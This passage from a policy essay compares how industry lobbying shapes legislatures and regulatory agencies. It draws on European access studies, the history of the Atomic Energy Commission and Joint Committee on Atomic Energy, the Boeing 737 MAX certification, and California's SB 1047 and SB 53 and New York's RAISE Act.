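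Pakull and colleagues think the consultations have the unwelcome side effect of leaving non-business groups with little for the later stages, because these groups use so much of their limited resources at the Commission. In a made-up example, a business association has 400 staff days for a law and a charity has 100. If each uses 80 days on the consultation, the association has 320 left for Parliament and the agencies and the charity has 20. The association's advantage grows from four times the charity's resources to 16 times.

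These results make it hard to treat bureaucrats as a single group. The Commission and the regulatory agencies are both staffed by unelected officials, but business had an advantage only at the agencies. The timing of the decision and the help given to poorer groups may matter as much as whether the decision-makers are elected. However, the survey covered associations, and the largest AI companies also lobby under their own names.

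### Who gets access

The number of meetings a group has with policymakers depends on both how often it asks and how often they agree, except when policymakers seek it out themselves. Suppose companies request 100 meetings with bureaucrats and get 50, and request 40 with legislators and get 20. They meet bureaucrats two and a half times as often, even though bureaucrats and legislators agree to the same share of requests.

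Two European studies found that business has better access to officials than to legislators. In one, described by Pakull and colleagues, Dür and Mateo analyzed contacts between organized interests and policymakers in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Lithuania and Spain. Business associations had better access than other associations to executive institutions, both in national capitals and in Brussels, but no significant advantage in reaching legislatures.

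Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Pedersen compared interest groups' access to the bureaucracy, parliament and the media in Denmark. According to Pakull and colleagues, the study found that business groups had more than their share of access in every main venue, especially the bureaucracy. Citizen groups had more than their share in parliament.

A group's "share" here means its share of all interest groups. If business made up 40% of groups, a parliament that gave it 50% of meetings and a bureaucracy that gave it 70% would both appear to favor business. This standard of fairness is questionable because companies organize more easily than the public does, so business might already have too large a share of the groups. Using another standard would not change the difference between the venues, but a venue that looks neutral under this one might no longer look neutral.

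Hanegraaff and Berkhout, however, found that business and other groups were present in similar proportions at the Commission and the European Parliament. The contrast between legislators and bureaucrats may exist in some countries but be weak in Brussels, where the Commission deliberately seeks out non-business groups. Some of the disagreement may also come from method, since their study and Dür and Mateo's measured access differently.

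Officials may also meet with companies more often without favoring them, because they need technical facts to write even a strict rule, while legislators have more use for what campaign groups know about voters. This would produce the Danish pattern even if nobody's views changed. But frequent meetings with companies may determine which possibilities an official considers, for example when judging which tests can reveal a dangerous ability.

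### Who gets what they want

Few of these comparisons also measure results. An early one that does is Clarence Stone's 1976 study of local development policy, as summarized by Pakull and colleagues. Citizen groups had more influence when policies were debated in open public forums, while business-oriented elites were more likely to get their way in the quieter, more technical stages when officials carried the policies out.

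Stone's finding is the most direct evidence here that business does better with officials, and it fits the access studies. But it concerns local development decisions made half a century ago. The public forums and the technical stages also handled different questions, which might explain the result. Residents can easily understand and oppose a road through their neighborhood, but they may never learn how the city later sold the land beside it.

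For the EU as a whole, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall found that business was often less successful than other groups in shaping policy. They think this is because the Commission's interests have changed. It sided with business while it was removing barriers to trade between member countries, but it now wants to regulate the resulting market and has reason to work with citizen groups. Companies can therefore have many meetings and still not get the policies they want.

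This result doesn't show which institution resisted business, because the Commission, Parliament and Council make EU laws jointly. A researcher could compare the Commission's proposal with Parliament's amendments, but that would miss any concessions the Commission made before publishing its proposal. Suppose the Commission's staff initially want a law to allow a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Companies persuade them to propose 1 in 10,000, and Parliament later loosens this to 1 in 5,000. The published texts would show only Parliament loosening the limit, by a factor of two, although the Commission had already loosened it by a factor of ten.

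Two findings about American lobbying, one from each venue, don't settle the question because they measure different things. Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60% of the lobbying campaigns they followed failed to change policy. Of the changes the EPA made to its air-toxics rules in response to comments, 83% weakened the rules. The first figure counts attempts, including those by citizen groups, while the second counts only changes that were made. If companies asked the EPA for 1,000 changes and got 50, all of them weakening, the second figure would be 100% even though only 5% of the requests succeeded.

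### What the AI studies measure

Wei and colleagues counted how many of their 17 experts named each way for AI companies to influence policy. The experts named agenda-setting and advocacy most often. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies gain influence over the research that policymakers rely on, and nine mentioned information management, such as controlling what the government learns about a model. Seven mentioned policymakers' deference to high-status people in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

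These figures count the experts who thought of a channel and considered it important enough to mention. An expert who thought advocacy decided every AI bill would add no more to its total than one who thought it mattered slightly. Channels that work in secret would probably come up less often than visible ones. The experts also did not have to compare the same company's influence over Congress and over an agency, so the counts cannot show which of the two companies influence more.

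Several channels of industry influence operate before a question reaches a legislature or an agency. If companies have funded most of the research on a risk, a Senate aide and an agency scientist will read the same papers. If newspapers describe regulation mainly as a threat to the country's ability to compete with China, both will have to answer that objection. To the extent that the experts are right about agenda-setting, moving a decision about risk tolerance between Congress and an agency would leave some of the companies' influence unchanged.

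The AI Accountability Lab's count in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* measures press attention. The articles it counted covered the negotiation of one law and three summits that could not make binding rules, so they were unlikely to show an agency giving way to a company over a safety test.

Even articles about both legislatures and agencies would be hard to interpret, because reporters can follow a parliamentary vote more easily than a technical meeting. If companies improperly influenced 40 decisions in each venue, and the press reported half of those in the legislature and a tenth of those in the agency, researchers would count 20 cases in the legislature and four in the agency. They might then conclude that the legislature was five times as captured.

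### What a decisive comparison would need

In a fair test, the same companies would ask a legislature and an agency for the same change in risk tolerance, and both would have the power to grant it. Researchers would also need to know what each would have decided without the request.

An experiment could provide that knowledge. Kalla and Broockman varied whether an email mentioned donors. Researchers could similarly send the same request to legislators and officials, randomly vary whether it came from an AI developer or a university, and compare how much the developer's name changed the response in each venue.

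Congress is too small for a precise version of this experiment. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the meeting rate from 5% to 10%, an experimenter needs about 860 offices, split evenly into two groups, but the House and Senate have only 535 members. Testing whether the rise was larger in Congress than in an agency would take several times as many people, and no agency has hundreds of officials who can each decide to meet a developer about frontier AI. State legislatures have enough members, but few states have comparable agencies.

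A survey experiment could measure opinions instead of meetings. Legislative aides and agency staff would read the same evidence about an AI model and state the highest yearly chance of a catastrophe they would allow. A random half of each group would also read a memo from the model's developer. If the memo moved the aides' typical answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000 and the agency staff's from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000, the aides' answer would have risen by a factor of 2.5 and the agency staff's by a factor of 1.25.

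The survey would be good evidence about individuals, but they don't decide alone. An aide's boss has to win votes at several veto points, while an official's superiors may overrule her or fear a lawsuit. A single memo also doesn't capture the influence of years of acquaintance or the hope of a job. The survey might find aides easier to persuade than officials even if Congress as a whole were harder to influence than an agency.

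Researchers could study whole institutions by comparing states that set the same kind of AI rule by statute with states that set it through an agency. They would need a common measure of the results, since an "unreasonable risk" standard in one state could be stricter than a numerical limit in another. Legislatures that delegate may also differ from those that don't. A legislature that is friendly to developers might delegate to an agency it expected to be weak, and researchers would then blame the agency for the legislature's choice. Following a state before and after it moved the decision between the legislature and an agency would reduce this problem, but the reason for the move could also affect the result.

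Any such study would need to count bills that failed. Suppose legislatures decide in ten states and agencies decide in ten others. As in the earlier example, an attack would kill 1,000 people, and its yearly chance is 1 in 100 without a rule, 1 in 1,000 under a weak rule and 1 in 10,000 under a strict one. Eight legislatures pass nothing and two pass the strict rule, while all ten agencies adopt the weak one.

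| | Average expected deaths per state per year |
|---|---|
| Legislatures, counting only the two rules that passed | 0.1 |
| Agencies | 1 |
| Legislatures, counting all ten states | about 8 |

A study of enacted rules would find the legislatures ten times as strict as the agencies, even though people in the first group of states faced eight times the expected deaths. The researchers would still have to find out why the eight bills failed, because most bills die whether or not a company lobbies against them. A legislature that ran out of time would leave the same gap in the law as one that gave in to developers.

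## What happened when Congress and an agency governed nuclear power together?

Nuclear power is an unusually good case for comparing a legislature with an agency. From 1946 until the mid-1970s, one congressional committee wrote nearly all the American laws on atomic energy and one agency carried them out. Critics eventually accused both of serving the industry. Historians have worked through the records of both, so they can often tell whether the committee, the agency or the companies acted first.

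### A committee with unusual powers

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The law kept nuclear technology under government control and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, to run it. Some members of Congress disliked giving five people so much power, which probably helps explain why the law also set up a strong Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the AEC.

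The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the only permanent joint committee in modern times to have had the power to write legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examined it as a possible model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. Every bill on atomic energy went to it. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1951 had to submit certain decisions to it before acting on them. Most other members of Congress could not see the information it worked from. Senator Stuart Symington learned how many atomic weapons the military had only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, after 18 years on the Armed Services Committee.

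This arrangement removed several of the veto points that normally slow Congress down. One committee replaced the usual separate House and Senate committees and sent both chambers the same text, which they almost always passed when the committee was united. The invented developer from earlier has a 0.6 chance of winning at each of five veto points, and so gets a change through Congress 7.8% of the time. If both chambers simply follow one committee, only the committee and the president are left, and the developer succeeds 36% of the time (0.6²), as often as at an agency. Its chance of blocking an unwanted bill falls from 83% to 51%. The Joint Committee was therefore better for companies that wanted new legislation than for companies that wanted Congress to leave them alone.

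### An agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which was still making weapons, to encourage a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards.

Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the law mostly to the Cold War, though companies had also asked for easier access to secret technical data. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first, and they wanted to show that the technology behind the bomb could also do good. Most utilities hesitated because nuclear plants would cost far more than fossil fuel plants, and few people in the industry expected quick profits.

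Congress let the AEC decide how much risk to accept, and the agency defined its standard in words rather than numbers. It would permit construction if it had "reasonable assurance" that a plant could operate "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The commissioners who made that judgment also wanted reactors built. One of them, Willard Libby, said in 1955 that the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth.

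The Joint Committee was even more impatient. Its Democratic majority thought the AEC relied too heavily on private companies, and in 1956 two of its members, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed. The committee and the AEC disagreed about who should build reactors, but both believed the country needed them quickly.

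### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce at least as much nuclear fuel as it consumes. It was far more advanced than the reactors in earlier applications. Two months earlier, part of the core of the AEC's own small breeder in Idaho had melted during an experiment that went wrong in about two seconds.

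*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that in June the safeguards panel told the AEC that it lacked the information to be sure the plant could run at that site without endangering the public. Members disagreed about how likely further experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineering professor who led the panel's review, said he was about 95% confident that they would and put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50%. He thought the panel should take the most cautious position and leave the commissioners "to decide what probability of an accident they are willing to accept", given the national importance of the program.

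The Joint Committee learned of the panel's warning almost by accident. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted to convince a House appropriations subcommittee that private industry was making progress, so he mentioned that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking in August. His agency had not yet approved the plant. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money. He then described the letter to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee. The AEC offered Anderson a copy if the committee would keep it confidential, and he refused. The AEC would not give Michigan's governor a copy.

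In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. They called it "conditional" because the utilities would have to resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but he feared that waiting might delay an important program.

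The permit meets the first two steps of Carpenter and Moss's test more easily than the third. The AEC's own standard of reasonable assurance can represent the public interest, and Vance came close to conceding that the permit fell short of it. The evidence for the third step, that industry caused the shortfall, is much weaker. The utilities pushed for the permit, but the AEC had invited such projects, Strauss wanted a plant he could point to, and the Joint Committee was threatening to make the government build reactors if companies did not. The permit also exposed nobody to radiation, although an agency may find it harder to refuse an operating license once a company has spent millions on a plant.

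The Joint Committee's response can look like a legislature correcting a captured agency. Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings. In 1957 he got Congress to give the safeguards panel a permanent legal basis, make its reports on license applications public and require a hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes.

But the committee's motives were mixed. Its Democrats had just lost the vote on government-built reactors, an election was three months away, and Anderson and Strauss had a bitter personal feud. Anderson and Holifield encouraged others to challenge the permit, and three labor unions did so at the end of August. One union official told his union's president that the case would show Strauss was willing to relax safety requirements to prove a point about private enterprise.

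Anderson also had his staff study whether the same agency should both promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against separating the two jobs, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. The AEC kept both jobs for another 17 years. The unions took their case to the Supreme Court, which upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

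### Insurance against a catastrophe

The companies raised the issue of insurance first. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee that a reactor accident could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for. Insurers then pooled their resources and by 1956 could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had offered any other industry, but the companies wanted more. McCune warned in 1957 that without a government program General Electric would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois, and Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel into its plant near New York City.

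Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million and capped the industry's liability at the total. According to Walker and Wellock, Anderson, a former insurance executive, chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give industry an unlimited commitment. In 1956, the AEC's staff had advised the commissioners that the need for a law depended on whether the industry would go ahead without one. The staff did not expect new technical information to settle the matter.

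Congress had an estimate of the damage that the limit would leave uncovered. In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of the worst accident that could plausibly happen at a large reactor near a city. The scientists calculated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage, though they thought it extremely unlikely. The $560 million available under the act would have covered 8% of that property damage.

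Price-Anderson satisfies the third step of the test better than any other nuclear episode, because companies asked for the law, threatened to stop work without it and got it. Whether it moved policy away from the public interest is harder to say. Without it, victims could have claimed only the $60 million of insurance and whatever the plant's owner could pay, so the law probably raised what most of them would have received. But some plants would not have opened without it, and people living near them would have faced no risk from them. The law therefore increased the risk the country accepted. Congress did this openly, after the worst case had been published, and Carpenter and Moss think such a choice by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture.

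In 1964, with the act due for renewal, the AEC had Brookhaven update the study for the much larger reactors utilities were starting to order. The new worst case was about 45,000 deaths, 13 times the earlier figure. The AEC told the Joint Committee in general terms that an accident could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated, but did not publish the update. Congress renewed the act in 1965, and the public did not see the working papers until 1973. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the danger is that an agency hides bad news from Congress. Here the committee overseeing the agency had at least an outline of the bad news and did not publish it either.

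### Radiation limits

The AEC did have numerical limits for the radiation that plants release in normal operation. It took them from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a private body of experts with no legal authority. The committee had tightened its limits several times, which does not look like a steady drift toward lax rules. The limit for workers went from 0.1 roentgen a day in 1934 to 0.3 a week in the late 1940s, and then to an average of 5 rem a year, about a third of the previous limit. (For X-rays the two units are equal.) For the public, the AEC allowed 0.5 rem a year for an individual and an average of 0.17 for a large population.

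In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, argued that the radiation limits were far too loose. They estimated that if everyone in the United States received the permitted population dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, and they later raised the figure to 32,000. In a population of about 200 million, the first estimate meant a yearly risk of about 1 in 12,000 for each person. The AEC replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from much higher doses, and that the whole country could not possibly receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. Most radiation specialists agreed with the agency.

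The dispute was partly about which risk to count. Gofman and Tamplin calculated the harm the rule would allow, while the AEC considered the harm plants were likely to do. In 1968, most plants released less than 3% of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1% in gases. At 1% of the permitted dose, Gofman and Tamplin's own method would give 170 cases instead of 17,000.

The AEC proposed in June 1971 to cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100, and industry representatives protested. This suggests that the agency was not captured, though most plants were already releasing so little that the cut would probably have reduced their margin for error more than it raised their costs. Outsiders had also pressured the AEC into acting. In May 1969, several months before Gofman and Tamplin spoke up, Minnesota had ordered a new plant to keep its releases to about 3% of what the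 AEC allowed.

### The emergency cooling tests

Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, after General Electric and Westinghouse sold some at a loss to create a market. Utilities bought 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew sevenfold, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. Utilities complained bitterly about delays, and one executive compared the licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition.

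The new reactors were also several times larger than any the industry had run. The safeguards panel worried that if a large core lost its cooling water and melted, it might break through the containment building meant to keep radiation in. In 1967 an AEC task force agreed that this could happen if the emergency cooling system failed. Nobody had much experimental evidence that it would work. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but the project was badly behind schedule. The agency had moved money from it and from other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which both the AEC and the Joint Committee considered urgent.

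In smaller experiments in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, engineers heated a model core nine inches long (a real one was twelve feet), let its water escape and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The AEC's methods of calculation had not predicted this loss, though the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways for the result to prove that emergency cooling would fail.

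Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. At the time, the agency was trying to protect funding for the breeder, and the committee and the utilities were pressing it to license plants faster. In June 1971 it issued interim cooling requirements that would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, formed two years earlier to protest the misuse of technology, called the requirements vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. The agency then held public hearings, which took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and its experts openly disagreed with one another there. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim requirements.

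In 1956 the Joint Committee embarrassed the AEC for ignoring a safety warning, but by 1971 pressure from the committee was one of the AEC's reasons for hiding one. This probably changed because the committee had less to gain from a fight over safety once the industry was growing and the AEC was backing the breeder reactor. The committee's legal right to full information didn't help here because the committee relied on the AEC to tell it that there was something to know.

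### Outsiders break up the arrangement

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a subgovernment, in which a committee, an agency and an industry run a policy field together with little outside scrutiny. Several outsiders weakened this one in the 1970s.

At the end of 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its actions. The AEC read the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. The agency was already overwhelmed with applications and feared longer delays. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery of the Act".

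The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, and his colleagues decided not to appeal, although utilities protested. That October he told an industry meeting that it should not expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles. Congress abolished the agency in 1974. It gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotional work to a separate research agency.

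The Joint Committee lasted a little longer. In 1974 the House gave another committee the right to review civilian nuclear programs. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". House Democrats stripped it of power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that this collapse happened because opponents of nuclear power changed how the public saw the technology and took the dispute to venues that the subgovernment did not control. Calvert Cliffs and Minnesota's radiation limit both fit this explanation, since a court in the first case and a state in the second took up a question that the AEC and the Joint Committee had previously decided themselves.

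### Industry pressure or belief in the technology?

| Episode | Who moved first | Did policy move toward what companies wanted? | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi permit, 1956 | The AEC, which invited projects, and the utilities that applied | Yes | Weak, because the AEC wanted the plant itself |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Companies | Yes | Strong |
| Unpublished accident study, 1965 | The AEC | Yes, if secrecy helped sales | Weak |
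| Radiation limits, 1969–71 | Minnesota, then scientists the AEC funded | No | None |
| Emergency cooling, 1966–73 | The safeguards panel and AEC researchers | Partly, since the AEC played down the problem but limited some plants' power | Moderate, through complaints about delay |
| Environmental review, 1970–71 | Congress, then environmentalists in court | At first, until the court reversed it | Moderate |

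Companies clearly caused only one of these six outcomes, and several scholars have argued that the government's commitment to nuclear power explains more than industry pressure does. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal studied the Joint Committee in 1961, and the Congressional Research Service quotes their conclusion that its essence was "its positive sense of mission". They thought the country would have spent much less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had been in charge. Green was not neutral, since he was a former AEC lawyer and had met with the unions as they planned their challenge to the Fermi permit.

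The historian Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that government experts promoted commercial reactors before there was much demand for them, and that the public debate grew out of disagreements among those experts. The emergency cooling dispute fits this account especially well, since the doubts started with the AEC's own advisers and laboratories.

Mazuzan and Walker also emphasize commitment. They note that in 1956 no public-interest group actively opposed nuclear power, and that the outsiders who took an interest in the Fermi case, including the state of Michigan, were also eager to promote it. They wrote their history as employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor. They say the agency placed no restrictions on them, and their account of the Fermi permit is unflattering to the AEC.

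The AEC's own commitment to nuclear power explains what it did in the 1950s better than what it did after 1965. In the 1950s it was coaxing reluctant utilities into building reactors, so it makes little sense to say that they had captured it. Later the industry had large investments waiting for licenses and complained about every delay, so industry pressure and the AEC's own beliefs favored the same decisions. The dispute over the heated water that plants discharged into rivers shows how hard the two influences are to separate. The AEC feared that nuclear power would lose business if coal plants didn't face the same rules, so it opposed bills that would have let it regulate this pollution only at nuclear plants. The utilities wanted to avoid the cost of cooling equipment, but the AEC might have taken the same position even if no utility had asked.

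On this evidence the charge of capture is mostly unproven against both the agency and the committee. But an official who accepts too much risk out of enthusiasm endangers people living near the plants as much as one who does it to please a company, so a country could give the decision to whichever body companies find harder to influence and still get a lax standard. The officials behind the 1954 act worried about losing a race with the Soviet Union, and officials who now worry about losing an AI race with China could loosen a risk tolerance without prompting from developers.

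### A company that went to Congress

Industry pressure is easier to see in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' own employees to certify parts of their aircraft on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to check everything. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more of this work and made it harder for the agency to take that work back. In 2019 Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles reported in the New York Times that Boeing had lobbied for these provisions.

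Later that month a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose such systems and required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf.

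The 2018 law cannot have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the plane more than a year earlier under its existing powers. The agency already depended on Boeing, and Congress then wrote more of that dependence into law. Boeing's lobbying makes the third step of the test easier to satisfy here than in most of the nuclear episodes. But the Senate passed the bill 93 to 6, and many who voted for it may have sincerely believed that delegation saved time without making flying less safe.

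## Have AI firms changed the risk standards in bills?

Reporters traced Boeing's part in the 2018 aviation law after the planes had crashed. Some AI companies have made their requests to legislators in public letters, so anyone can compare those requests with successive drafts of the bills. The most complete record is for California's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024 but never became law.

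### SB 1047 as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, developers had to decide whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability included the ability to help someone kill many people with a biological weapon, or cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

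A developer that could not exclude the possibility had to write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against these harms. It could not start training or release the model while an "unreasonable risk" remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety standards and review the developers' yearly certifications.

Legislators amended the bill ten times. By June they had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "reasonable assurance" and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but no longer a ban on training one. The same committee also tightened the bill by adding outside audits and removing an exemption that had let developers avoid most duties for models they judged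 safe.

### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science of AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions worked, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might require useless ones.

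Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own safety plan, and that the state mostly check whether the developer was honest about it. In return for that freedom, a developer would share liability if a catastrophe happened partly because its plan fell short of best practice.

The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. Two weeks later, both chambers approved the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which met some of Anthropic's requests but not others.

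| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | The text that passed in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over its main duties, and a nine-member board stayed |
| Before any harm, punish only missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: the largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek an injunction |
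| Let the quality of the safety plan count in judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform prices for models and computing | Yes |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the modification cost at least $10 million | Yes, nearly as requested |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | No |
| Drop identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | No |
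| Drop the catch-all category of other grave harms | No |
| Exclude contractors from the whistleblower rules | No, though the procedure became simpler |

In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain.

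### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable assurance depends on the result, since a developer needs good grounds for believing that its model is safe enough, whereas reasonable care depends on whether the developer did what a reasonable person would have done in its position.

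If every competent developer runs 300 trials of a dangerous task, a company that does the same and sees no failures has probably taken reasonable care. But 300 trials without a failure give almost no assurance that the failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000. The final text still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the stated risk tolerance stayed the same, but developers had less to prove.

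Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged that the change to "reasonable care" probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

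Anthropic had complained about the "reasonable assurance" requirement, but it wanted courts to consider "reasonable care" only after a catastrophe and had not asked legislators to use that phrase throughout the bill. Its letter is linked much more closely to the end of the Frontier Model Division. Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's AI institute, who still opposed the bill, said the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

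Wiener had other reasons to soften the bill. On the day the committee amended it, eight California Democrats in the US House urged Newsom to veto it. Calvin says the division was cut because of worries about the cost of a new office, and that start-ups as well as large companies disliked the pricing rule. A sponsor short of votes might have made the same changes even if Anthropic had never written.

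Still, the amendments come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the nuclear history except the Price-Anderson Act. A company made specific requests, within a month the legislature moved the text closer to many of them, and the sponsor acknowledged the connection. It is still unclear whether the earlier text served the public better, which is the test's first step. A clearer legal standard might have been worth some loss of rigor, and in August the legislature also added protections, including binding rules for auditors and a duty to publish safety plans.

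### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, Meta said it would harm open-source AI, and the US Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Newsom to veto it. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

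In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also disliked its strict standards for large systems that performed only basic functions, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

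The first objection fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 a year later. That law places most of its duties on developers of the largest models who also have at least $500 million in annual revenue, a narrower group than SB 1047 would have covered. He may have accepted SB 53 because its duties are lighter, and by then an expert group he appointed after the veto had reported. But industry's opposition to SB 1047 would also explain why he treated the two bills differently, and we can't tell from the veto message how much that opposition influenced him.

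### Laws that let developers choose

SB 53 contained no standard for catastrophic risk when Wiener introduced it in January 2025, only a statement that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models. He added whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster in February, and safety duties that summer, after Newsom's experts issued their report. The final law requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes the thresholds it has chosen for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages that risk. The state can fine a company that publishes no framework, lies about it or breaks it, but the law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

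The law, SB 53, also defines catastrophe more narrowly in one respect. Its damage threshold is more than $1 billion, while SB 1047's was $500 million. A cyberattack that cost $700 million would have counted under the vetoed bill but does not count under the law.

SB 53 resembles the framework Anthropic proposed in July 2024 more than it resembles SB 1047. Companies write their own safety plans, the state enforces honesty about them, and developers have 15 days to report most incidents, a deadline Anthropic had sought unsuccessfully in 2024. But the law omits the other half of Anthropic's proposal, shared liability after a catastrophe. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, developers could declare "very weak" safety practices and risk only public disapproval. It still endorsed SB 53, which became law despite OpenAI's lobbying against it.

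Senator Scott Wiener's account of SB 53 attributes little to lobbyists. His office says the bill turns into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so that all developers compete on equal terms. This would explain both the bill's mild text and its support from a leading developer. It also means that the companies had largely written the standard before any legislator took it up.

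New York's legislature went further with the RAISE Act, which both chambers passed in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments, which became law in 2026, removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office in its financial regulator.

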